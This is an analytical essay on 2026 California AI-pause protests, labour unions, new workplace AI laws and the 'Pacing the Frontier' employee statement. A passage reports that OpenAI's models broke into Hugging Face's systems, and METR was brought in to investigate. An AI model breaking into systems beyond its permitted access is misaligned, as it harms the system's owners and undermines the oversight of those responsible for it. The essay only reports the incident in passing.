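They also cite research suggesting why unions would be valuable partners. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising. A union already has members who know one another and have organised before. PauseAI's jobs campaign therefore plans coalitions with unions and healthcare workers, as well as student groups, parents' associations and the creative industries.

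This is the international organisation's strategy. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders and approach, so the people who held the orange banner in San Francisco may not have shared it.

Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly the idea that a movement impresses politicians through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A wider coalition gains numbers but risks its unity. Da Rui and Fournes want a "broad church" that spans mainstream politics, but they also plan "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment" and list drift away from the mission among the main dangers. They propose to let people come for many reasons but give them "one clear, defensible demand".

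Mehta wanted the July march to work the same way, welcoming people with other complaints about AI but defining the protest by the conditional pause and the dangers of worthless labour, disempowerment and catastrophe. Mehta also saw the crowd as an audience and a chance to "understand and shape the conversations" outside circles already worried about advanced AI. Someone who came to protest about a data centre might reasonably have objected to adding to the numbers while others decided what the march was about.

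There is a little evidence that a narrow demand also attracts people, since it drew Sloan to the march. He is only one person, and he might have tolerated any number of motives in the crowd as long as the demand stayed the same. But the large banners in Hunter's photographs did not mention work, so a passer-by worried about layoffs would have had to read Mehta's post to learn that the march was meant to be about the future of labour.

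Even PauseAI's jobs page, which focuses on the link between job loss and loss of human control, includes the line "This is not a campaign to save any one job." Union members, by contrast, pay dues largely so that their union will try to protect their jobs.

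## Where the two sets of demands fit and where they conflict

The marchers wanted a promise from the heads of a few AI companies, and the employees wanted better treatment from their employers. Four of the five demands in the table below come from the July protests and the dispute at Meta. The fifth, that a person should check any dismissal decided by software, comes from California's unions, and the state made it law at the end of September.

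| Demand | Harm it addresses | Who could grant it | Effect on the other fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | loss of control over future models | all the major developers together, or governments by treaty | slows future automation, but leaves employers free to cut jobs with existing models |
| Minimum severance | loss of income after a layoff | each employer, or a legislature | none |
| Voluntary exits first | forced layoffs | each employer, or a legislature | none |
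| Consent to data collection | surveillance, and staff training their own replacements | each employer, or a legislature | slight, if refusals slow the training of AI agents |
| Human oversight of dismissals by software | mistaken or unfair dismissals | each employer, or a legislature | slight, because a person stays responsible for one kind of decision |

None of these demands would deal with both fears. A company could grant all four job demands and keep training a model it might be unable to control. The big developers could all agree to the pause and still lay off thousands of people.

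Suppose a company employs 100 programmers. The best existing models could do the work of 20 of them, and the next generation could do the work of 50. The company has cut five jobs so far. A pause today would protect the 30 programmers whose work only the next generation could do, but the company could still cut another 15 jobs using existing models. How much a pause would help workers therefore depends on how fully employers already use the current models. If most have barely started using them, AI layoffs could continue for years into a pause.

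A pause might speed up job losses at first. Companies that could no longer compete by building better models would try to get more out of their existing ones, and chips that had been training new models could run old ones instead. That would make AI cheaper to use, so employers could automate work that is not worth automating at today's prices. The effect might be small, since investors would probably also buy fewer chips during a pause, but campaigners who promise workers that a pause will save their jobs should account for it.

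Severance, by contrast, helps with layoffs whatever their cause but hardly slows automation. A company that replaces an employee with software and saves the whole salary recovers 16 weeks of severance in 16 weeks, or a little longer after paying for the software. Severance also doesn't affect how a laboratory tests its models or whether anyone can switch them off.

### Shared interests

A pause would still help workers somewhat, because unions would have longer to negotiate before AI becomes a better substitute for their members. The 30 programmers in the example would have time to win a contract or learn another trade.

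The two fears coincide most closely in AI research. Recursive self-improvement, which the marchers most wanted to prevent, would also take work away from the engineers and scientists who build AI. If a laboratory agreed with its staff that no model would take over a research task without human review, the agreement would protect some jobs and slow the process Trazzi fears. But it would cover only a few thousand highly paid people, who are not the workers most unions have in mind.

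More broadly, both sides want a say in how companies deploy AI. Sloan marched in July partly because he thought society should have years to deliberate about the technology. The Tech Workers Coalition, a group of tech employees, wants "a real say in how the technology [they] build impacts our communities", according to its website, as quoted in KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). Sloan and the coalition both object to a handful of executives deciding alone.

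The two groups may mean different things by "deployment", however. A hospital union usually means the day a hospital starts using a new tool on its wards. Someone worried about loss of control may care more about a model that a laboratory never releases but uses to write its next training program. A union could win a veto over the hospital's tools and still have no influence over the laboratory's model.

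### Conflicting interests

A pause would be expensive for some of the people the organisers hoped to recruit. AI companies pay many of their engineers partly in shares. An engineer who receives $150,000 a year in shares would lose $30,000 a year if a pause cut the share price by a fifth, even if they kept their job. Google also gives shares to employees who don't work on frontier models, so they would lose money too. Some engineers who train new models might have no work during a pause.

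This conflict can be partly resolved. A pause agreement could offer paid garden leave, which the Google union wants after layoffs, to staff whose work it stopped. They would keep their income and visas, and would have less reason to join a developer outside the agreement. Nobody in the July protests appears to have proposed this, but it would give frontier engineers a reason they otherwise lack to support a pause.

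The Google union's case for severance also rests on the company's wealth. If a pause lowered Google's value, the company would have a better excuse for cutting jobs and a stronger argument against generous terms.

Workers and marchers can also disagree about existing tools. Freedman, the Google engineer who complained of having to use AI that doesn't work, might benefit from a better model. A pause would leave him with the one he has, although developers could still improve the software around it.

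The two sets of demands also conflict somewhat over corporate power. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) welcomed a new California law that gives the state more tools against monopolies that drive down wages. A voluntary pause would require the largest AI companies to agree with one another to hold back their products, and competition law usually forbids such agreements. It could also preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began. A pause imposed by governments would not need an agreement between companies, but it could still preserve that lead.

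The two groups could still work together despite these conflicts, since coalitions often contain people who want different things. But if the causes had merged after July, the autumn protests should have had some of the same organisers, or at least some of the same demands.

### The San José rally

On Tuesday 1 September, dozens of workers gathered outside San José City Hall to launch the People's Tech Coalition, an alliance of unions, community organisations and youth groups. San José Spotlight (2026) reports that the coalition wanted stronger limits on AI tools at work, and wanted workers to have more control over their personal data and a guaranteed part in decisions about new technology.

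The speakers described technology that was already in use. Tajinder Singh, a security officer and board member of the union SEIU-USWW, said security companies track guards through phone apps and cameras in their cars, and can listen to their conversations. Richard Barnes, who works at a Safeway supermarket, said grocery staff were mainly worried about self-checkout machines. A pause on frontier models would not affect the cameras or the self-checkout machines.

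Maria Noel Fernandez, who runs the South Bay chapter of the advocacy group Working Partnerships USA, told the rally that "we must be the ones who decide how technology is used", not corporations or chief executives. A marcher in July could have said the same. But San José Spotlight mentions no speaker who called for a pause or warned about extinction. The coalition's other concerns were software that landlords use to set rents and cameras that read number plates.

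San José's city unions were asking for more than the Google petitioners had. In contract talks, they wanted a guarantee that the city would not use new AI tools to shrink its workforce. Such a guarantee would protect jobs from existing models, which neither a pause nor severance can do. The talks had stalled partly over this demand.

### Senate Bill 947

One of the coalition's first campaigns was for Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The state legislature gave the bill final approval the day before the rally. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a previous version in 2025, signed it on 30 September.

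The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation that an employer uses in decisions about people. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on it must have a person corroborate the result, for example by looking at the employee's work or interviewing witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the result, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

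The employer must also tell the dismissed employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and, if asked, describe the data behind the decision. If someone shows that software played a part, the employer must prove that it followed these rules or did not rely primarily on the software. This matters because an employee has little chance of finding out how the employer's software works.

The law lets a reviewer corroborate the software's result with the same data the software used, so a fault in the data could make both wrong. It also sets no minimum time for a review. If software flagged 300 warehouse workers in a week and one person reviewed them all in 40 hours, each case would get eight minutes. Laboratory staff supervising an AI that does research would face a similar difficulty on a much larger scale.

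The penalty is $500 per violation. If each unlawful dismissal counts as one violation, a company that dismissed 100 people by software alone would owe $50,000. Under the Google union's minimum severance, a single engineer on $200,000 would get more than that, about $61,500. The state can also seek punitive damages, so the total could be higher, but employees cannot use the law to sue for damages. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have let them. Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a driver off from an app. The final version therefore probably does less for gig workers, many of whom are contractors.

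The law would not have met the Google petitioners' demand for an end to rating quotas, because a rating that a manager chooses is not the output of software. It would matter at Google if the company relied on an AI system's scores of employees to dismiss them.

Its effect on loss of control is indirect at best. Kulveit and colleagues feared that a firm that kept humans making its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. A law that binds every employer in California reduces that pressure, at least between companies in the state. But it applies to only one kind of decision, and it would not stop a laboratory from having a model do its research.

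Lorena Gonzalez, the labour federation's president, was welcoming a law about bosses who use software to manage staff when she called for more regulation "to ensure we're controlling this technology, not being controlled by it". On their own, her words could be a slogan from the July march. But in the situation the law addresses, people still control the AI, and the workers' complaint is that those people are their employers.

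### Other laws signed in September

Senate Bill 947 was part of a larger package. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counts nine AI bills that unions had pressed Newsom to sign. Newsom signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected healthcare workers.

Senate Bill 951 addresses the dispute over whether AI is causing layoffs. A California State Assembly committee noted that the state already required 60 days' notice of a mass layoff but did not require employers to reveal whether AI was behind it. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer whose layoffs result wholly or in substantial part from automation must include in its notice the number of jobs affected, the tasks it will automate and the type of AI it will use. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

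These notices should make AI-washing riskier, since a chief executive who credits AI for job cuts when talking to investors will find it awkward to leave AI out of the official notice. But they will miss many cuts, because the rule applies only to layoffs large enough to need a notice, generally 50 or more people at one site within 30 days. It also seems to exclude companies that cut staff only to pay for data centres. The final law does not give workers 90 days' notice or the first chance to bid for other jobs at the company, although GovBuddy's summary, which appears to describe an earlier version of the bill, still lists both.

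The data collection at Meta also seems to fall outside the new rules. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes one law restricting AI surveillance that infers employees' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and another that generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Neither covers recording mouse movements and keystrokes at a desk to train an AI agent, so Meta's employees would still need the company's agreement or a different law.

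A few of the September laws go further and forbid replacing workers with AI. One prevents California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, and another requires public school employees to be human. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, welcomes the package but adds that these are some of the only such protections in the country. Unlike a pause, the bans on replacement apply to existing models, but they don't protect programmers at private companies.

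On the day he signed the workplace bills, Newsom also approved a measure against catastrophic risk. It requires companies that make genetic material to order to check who their customers are and what they are buying, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). This could make it harder for someone to build a biological weapon with AI's help, but it does not address the risk of AI escaping human control. Newsom also left open the possibility of calling legislators back for a special session on AI, as ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. California could restrict the AI laboratories within its borders, which include most of the leading American ones, but it could not impose the worldwide pause that the marchers wanted.

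The unions' success owed much to influence that the marchers lacked. Johnson reports that labour leaders had told Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, that the bills would affect whether they supported him. Stop the AI Race had no comparable bloc of votes or endorsements to offer, and it was asking for much more.

### Protests at Dreamforce

Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, drew two protests that could easily have been combined. On Tuesday 15 September about 100 people gathered outside with drums and picket signs. Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026) reports that they wanted Salesforce to cancel its contracts with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, to support security guards who were preparing to strike, and to sign a "democracy pledge". The guards' union, SEIU-USWW, helped to organise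 the protest, and one of its board members had spoken in San José two weeks earlier.

Gazetteer SF lists no demand about AI. But a photograph with Johnson's article shows a protester with a sign reading "workers over AI profits", and according to the caption, the rally was also against an "AI job takeover". Most likely, some people in the crowd were worried about AI and jobs, but the organisers were mainly concerned with other things.

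Two days later Stop the AI Race held its own rally there, and Torrez counted about two dozen people. The union-led protest had drawn about four times as many, including people worried about AI and jobs. A joint protest would have been the easiest test of the broad coalition that campaigners had been hoping for.

Salesforce was also an odd target for the demand for a conditional pause, because it sells business software and is not one of the frontier developers whose promise the marchers wanted. It made more sense as a place to protest about companies replacing staff with AI.

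The union-led protest combined the causes of immigration, democracy and the guards' working conditions. Tech employees have also organised around similar issues, not only their own pay. More than 1,400 Salesforce employees signed a letter in February asking the company to cancel any potential business with ICE. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager and an organiser of the Tech Workers Coalition, told KQED that he became active over the use of Google's technology in the war in Gaza. In both cases, workers objected to what customers do with existing products, which a pause on frontier models would not change.

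### Protests on 29 September and 14 November

On 29 September, the day before Newsom signed the labour bills, protesters went to OpenAI's developer conference, where the company presents its tools to people who build software with its models. A pause would leave most of those developers in business, but a ban on replacing workers with AI would directly threaten many of them. The venue therefore suits a protest about jobs at least as well as one about loss of control.

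The march on 14 November came closest to joining the two causes. Its demands included both an end to making AI smarter and an end to automating workers out of their jobs. The two demands complement each other. The first would stop companies from building more dangerous models but leave the current ones in offices, and the second would stop employers from using those to replace people.

Both items also go further than the July demands. An unconditional call to stop making AI smarter is closer to what Reichstadter demanded on hunger strike than to what Trazzi demanded. To stop employers from replacing workers with automation, nearly every large employer would have to agree, or a law would have to be far broader than the ones that protect California's teachers. A list like this might not have persuaded Sloan, who joined the July march because it had a single, achievable demand.

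The list is good evidence that the organisers wanted to unite the two causes, but it doesn't show whether workers or their unions had agreed to it. Indybay, a Bay Area news site where activists publish reports of their own protests, is useful for learning what participants wanted and how they saw the day. It is less reliable on the size of a crowd or the breadth of a coalition, because the writers have an interest in both. A union adopting the demand to stop making AI smarter, or a pause group helping to negotiate a contract, would be stronger evidence of a merger.

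## Employees of the AI companies

The organisers of the 11 July march wanted employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join it, even though it would stop outside their offices. Trazzi had appealed to DeepMind's staff as well as its managers when he began his hunger strike in 2025. Much of Mehta's invitation to the July march was about the reasons these employees might have for staying at home.

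Mehta wanted the employees mainly for their credibility. When a nurse or an artist says that AI is moving too fast, a listener may doubt that they know what the systems can do. An engineer who trains the models is harder to dismiss as ignorant, and takes a personal risk by asking the company to slow down. Mehta also thought that enough people were already trying to change the companies from inside, and that public pressure would help those people get the resources they needed.

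### Objections to marching

Mehta told employees worried about their careers that a background check was unlikely to turn up a protest and lose anyone a job. The post made an exception for people whose usefulness depended on one particular job, if they had strong evidence that the employer would reject them over the march. But a background check is the least likely way for a protest to hurt a career. A manager who recognises someone in a photograph can keep them off a sensitive project without one, and an engineer who wants to keep building frontier models has only a handful of other employers to try.

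Mehta conceded that employees might be photographed and face trouble at work. The suggested remedy was to go only if enough colleagues went too, because a story about ten employees would be about employees in general rather than any one of them. This applies the conditional pause to individuals, since nobody has to go first. But ten employees protesting outside their own office would also be bigger news than one, and more embarrassing for the company.

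Some employees feared being called hypocrites for building the technology they were protesting against. Mehta argued that their position was what made their presence valuable. This argument is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with the post's reassurance that they could attend "without being the story". Employees whom nobody noticed would make the crowd larger but contribute no inside knowledge, so to send the signal Mehta wanted, they had to accept the exposure that the post played down.

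Mehta told employees who felt they would be protesting against their own employer that they would be supporting a goal the companies had endorsed in principle. This argument was strongest for Anthropic, which had said in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. It was harder to reconcile with the views of some of the people they would be marching beside. At an earlier protest over OpenAI's military work, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* found a widespread feeling that the company's employees were complicit in something bad. Protesters there chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street.

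Mehta had asked moderates to come despite such chants, but one moderate could hardly change how a crowd of several hundred sounded, and would bear the full personal risk of attending. Employees faced a smaller version of the dilemma that keeps their companies racing. Staying home was the safest choice for each of them, even if they would all have preferred to march together.

### What California law protects

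Mehta told worried employees that two sections of California's Labor Code, both dating from 1937, gave them some protection. Section 1101 forbids employers to have any rule or policy that prevents employees from taking part in politics or tends to control their political activities. Section 1102 forbids them to use the threat of dismissal to make employees take up or give up a "particular course or line of political action". OpenAI could not, for example, lawfully warn its California staff that anyone seen at a political march would lose their job.

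A march asking private companies for a promise is less obviously political activity. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that these sections cover support for a cause as well as for a candidate, so they probably cover the July march. But Legal Aid at Work's *Your Right as an Employee to Engage in Political Activity* warns that the law in this area is still evolving.

The same organisation's guide for protesters, *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*, adds that two other sections of the code protect lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the employer's premises. But an employer may discipline people who miss work to protest without getting the time off approved, or whose political activity significantly disrupts its business. The July march was on a Saturday, but in September Trazzi again asked AI company employees to join a march, from nine until noon on a Thursday,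 so anyone with normal working hours would have needed to take leave.

Even on a Saturday, the protection has gaps. Most California employees work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Someone who lost their job a month after the march would have to show that they were dismissed because of it. The code would not normally help DeepMind's staff in London, and the right to march does not include a right to reveal what happens at work. According to The Hill, employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter in June 2024 that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to outsiders, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers of AI are not yet regulated.

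### Whether lab employees marched

No published account, including Hunter's and Sloan's, confirms that a current employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind took part in the July march. Some may well have attended without appearing in the coverage, since Mehta's post told them how to avoid attracting attention. But the public did not see the signal Mehta hoped for. The September appeal is unlikely to have done much better, given the small turnout Torrez reported for the campaign's rally outside Dreamforce that month.

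### "Pacing the Frontier"

On Tuesday 28 July, 17 days after the march, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

The statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is only a few sentences long. The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. They say the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can easily predict how much that would speed up progress, they write, but there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They conclude that society may therefore need the option to buy time, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They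 ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development.

A copy of the signatory list that a user called akrolsmir posted that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names and anonymous entries. Mowshowitz gives a total of 1,224 the next day, and Willison reports 1,324 in early August. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

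| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The DeepMind share is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. All three shares are from the first day, and people who had not signed by then may not have seen the statement. Many senior people signed, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, Pachocki and research chief Mark Chen from OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

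OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so signing it was much safer than marching. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared consequences at work, others attention from strangers. The list gave their employers, so they could still be counted as insiders, unlike employees who marched anonymously.

### Why it was not a call for a pause

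The marchers wanted chief executives to make a promise immediately. The statement's signatories instead ask a government to help prepare the means of slowing down, in case the world decides to. They don't ask any company to promise anything or to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause".

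Comments 70 of them left on the site show a wider range of opinion. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought that a badly planned attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Some signatories were close to the marchers' position, but the total number of signatories doesn't show how many.

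Mowshowitz thought the statement was deliberately vague, and he approved because more explicit wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Soares, whom Trazzi had expected to speak at the July march, welcomed the passage on automated research but objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He argued that a reader might take it to mean break-ins like the recent one, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He compared the statement to engineers praising a new bridge's benefits for commuters while disagreeing about whether its chance of disaster was 2% or 90%, and said that anyone responsible for such a bridge would close it.

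Soares is right that the statement understates what some of its signatories believe. But it was addressed to the federal government, and granting its request would also help the marchers. A conditional pause is safe to join only if companies can detect cheating, and the signatories wanted the government to help build tools for that, among other things.

A more cynical objection is that the companies want regulations that shut out smaller rivals, or want to advertise how powerful their products are. O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. His word is decent evidence about the signers he knows, but it can't settle the motives of executives, who may sincerely fear the technology and also see a commercial advantage in regulation.

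### Jobs in the statement and the comments

"Pacing the Frontier" doesn't mention jobs, wages or layoffs. It gives three reasons for buying time: dealing with emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. The mention of "emerging risks" follows a sentence about losing control of AI systems, though the phrase could be read to include unemployment.

A few of the comments mentioned jobs or the economy. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic said AI puts labour markets at risk, along with safety, democratic institutions and the environment, and called for binding regulation. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought slowing down would give society more time to handle "economic and cultural shocks". Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, mentioned having time to understand AI's economic effects. None of them asked for protection for their own jobs.

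Some signatories described the automation of their own work. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, was writing code himself a year earlier, but now he gives instructions to Claude, the company's AI model, which runs the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. Both presented this as a warning about speed, though a programmer at Oracle might have presented it as a threat of redundancy. Anthropic is growing quickly and competing hard for researchers, so Cloud and Joseph have less immediate reason than most programmers to worry about their pay.

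About 200 Google employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, whereas more than 4,500 had signed the petition for job security. The comparison is rough, because the petition had circulated for 18 months and "Pacing the Frontier" was aimed at people who work on frontier AI. The two groups may also overlap, since an employee could have signed both.

### The union bid at Google DeepMind

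DeepMind's staff in Britain had organised over a different danger, the military use of Google's AI. At the end of April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Critics feared this could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal.

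In early May, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as representatives of about 1,000 people. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed the bid. As Google pointed out in its reply, DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, so the 98% is weak evidence of how many of the 1,000 wanted a union.

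The employees wanted to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. They asked Google to restore a pledge it had removed from its website in February 2025, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. Nolan's account lists no demand about layoffs or a pause. A ban on military contracts would restrict how customers use Google's models, including those already on sale, but Google could still build more powerful ones.

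The union bid was more forceful than the July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which made a request to a government with no means of pressing it. The DeepMind employees gave Google ten working days to recognise their unions or agree to mediated talks before they began a legal process to compel recognition. Their campaign also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. One researcher told Nolan that a union could restore the influence Google's employees had in 2018, when protests and resignations made the company abandon a military project called Maven.

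A recognised union could in principle bargain over layoffs as well as ethics, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds might protect a researcher who did not want to help automate AI research. The union's members did not give either of these as a reason for wanting one.

### Speaking out and the October dismissals

Some employees of AI companies spoke publicly about extinction under their own names. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, two colleagues still at the company supported part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". All three had signed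 "Pacing the Frontier". However, a senior researcher whose chief executive says similar things is in a safer position than most employees.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October. A week later OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It did not say what the information was.

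The researchers give a different account, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

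Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers sent. Both could be partly true, because someone can break a rule about information while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but so had OpenAI's chief scientist and more than 300 of their colleagues, so signing it is unlikely to be why they lost their jobs.

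The case concerns giving outsiders the information they need to judge a company's safety. That is riskier than joining a march, and California's protections for political activity were not written to cover it. The case therefore doesn't contradict Mehta's claim that an employee could safely join a march. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know which message broke the rules have a reason to tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

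## Whether pairing jobs with extinction wins support

Campaigners who talk about jobs and extinction together hope that each fear will attract people who are unmoved by the other. Some critics think the two fears compete. Those who care mostly about workers complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and some safety advocates worry that adding other complaints would make their warning less clear.

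### The distraction debate

Alex Hanna, a sociologist and research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said that AI "is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class" in an interview for *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026). Hayes, who hosts a podcast for the news site Truthout, added that employers use AI far more often to watch, control and devalue workers than to eliminate them. In 2023, Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged readers of Scientific American to focus on AI's real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

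These critics argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that have already happened and suits technology companies by making their products sound powerful, according to the summary in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Such talk may also make layoffs look inevitable, because an employee who believes AI will soon surpass everyone has little reason to question a manager who says it has made a job unnecessary.

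*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the criticism holds only if talk of extinction has some effect, such as increasing investment in AI, and that effect then draws attention from present harms. According to the paper, the talk probably did not cause the investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. But executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms, according to the paper, as could talk that is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present problems. A campaign that opens with layoffs does not play down present problems.

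Leicht gave safety advocates the opposite warning in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, two weeks before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Leicht expected a mass movement to need fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, because arguments about loss of control are too complicated to draw large crowds. Leicht also argued that useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology, but members of a movement commit to particular demands and may see a new one as a betrayal. They also can't see whether the risk of extinction is falling, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths. More popular causes could therefore take over the movement. Leicht preferred separate, narrower groups, including ones about work, which could support particular bills.

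The demands at Bay Area marches did broaden to include jobs between July and November 2026. But the safety demand also became stronger, whereas Leicht had expected safety to lose influence.

### Whether one fear crowds out the other

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

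People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third, which may have been chance. Reading about existential risks therefore did not make them less worried about immediate harms.

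One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The third and larger experiment found no such drop.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

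People can also start worrying about extinction without worrying less about jobs, but a legislature has limited time for hearings. If a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and moves three of them from layoffs to extinction, workers lose out even though voters are as worried about jobs as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. California is mildly encouraging, since on the same day Newsom signed laws about AI at work and a measure against catastrophic risk.

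No group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read about jobs and extinction together. The experiments therefore weaken one objection to the pairing but can't show that it wins support. They also provide little evidence about Leicht's worry, which concerns what happens inside a movement over months or years.

### Job messages against extinction messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random,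 and asked which were the most and least compelling.

Jobs came first, children also ranked high, and existential risk came last. The order varied a little with age, and existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures preference between messages, so one of them had to come last. If everyone found a message about jobs slightly more compelling than one about extinction, the extinction message would lose every comparison between the two, even if it would have persuaded almost as many people on its own. The test also measures what people say would move them, which may not predict whether they act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with political action. People often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A campaign that opens with jobs may therefore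 win agreement without getting people to march.

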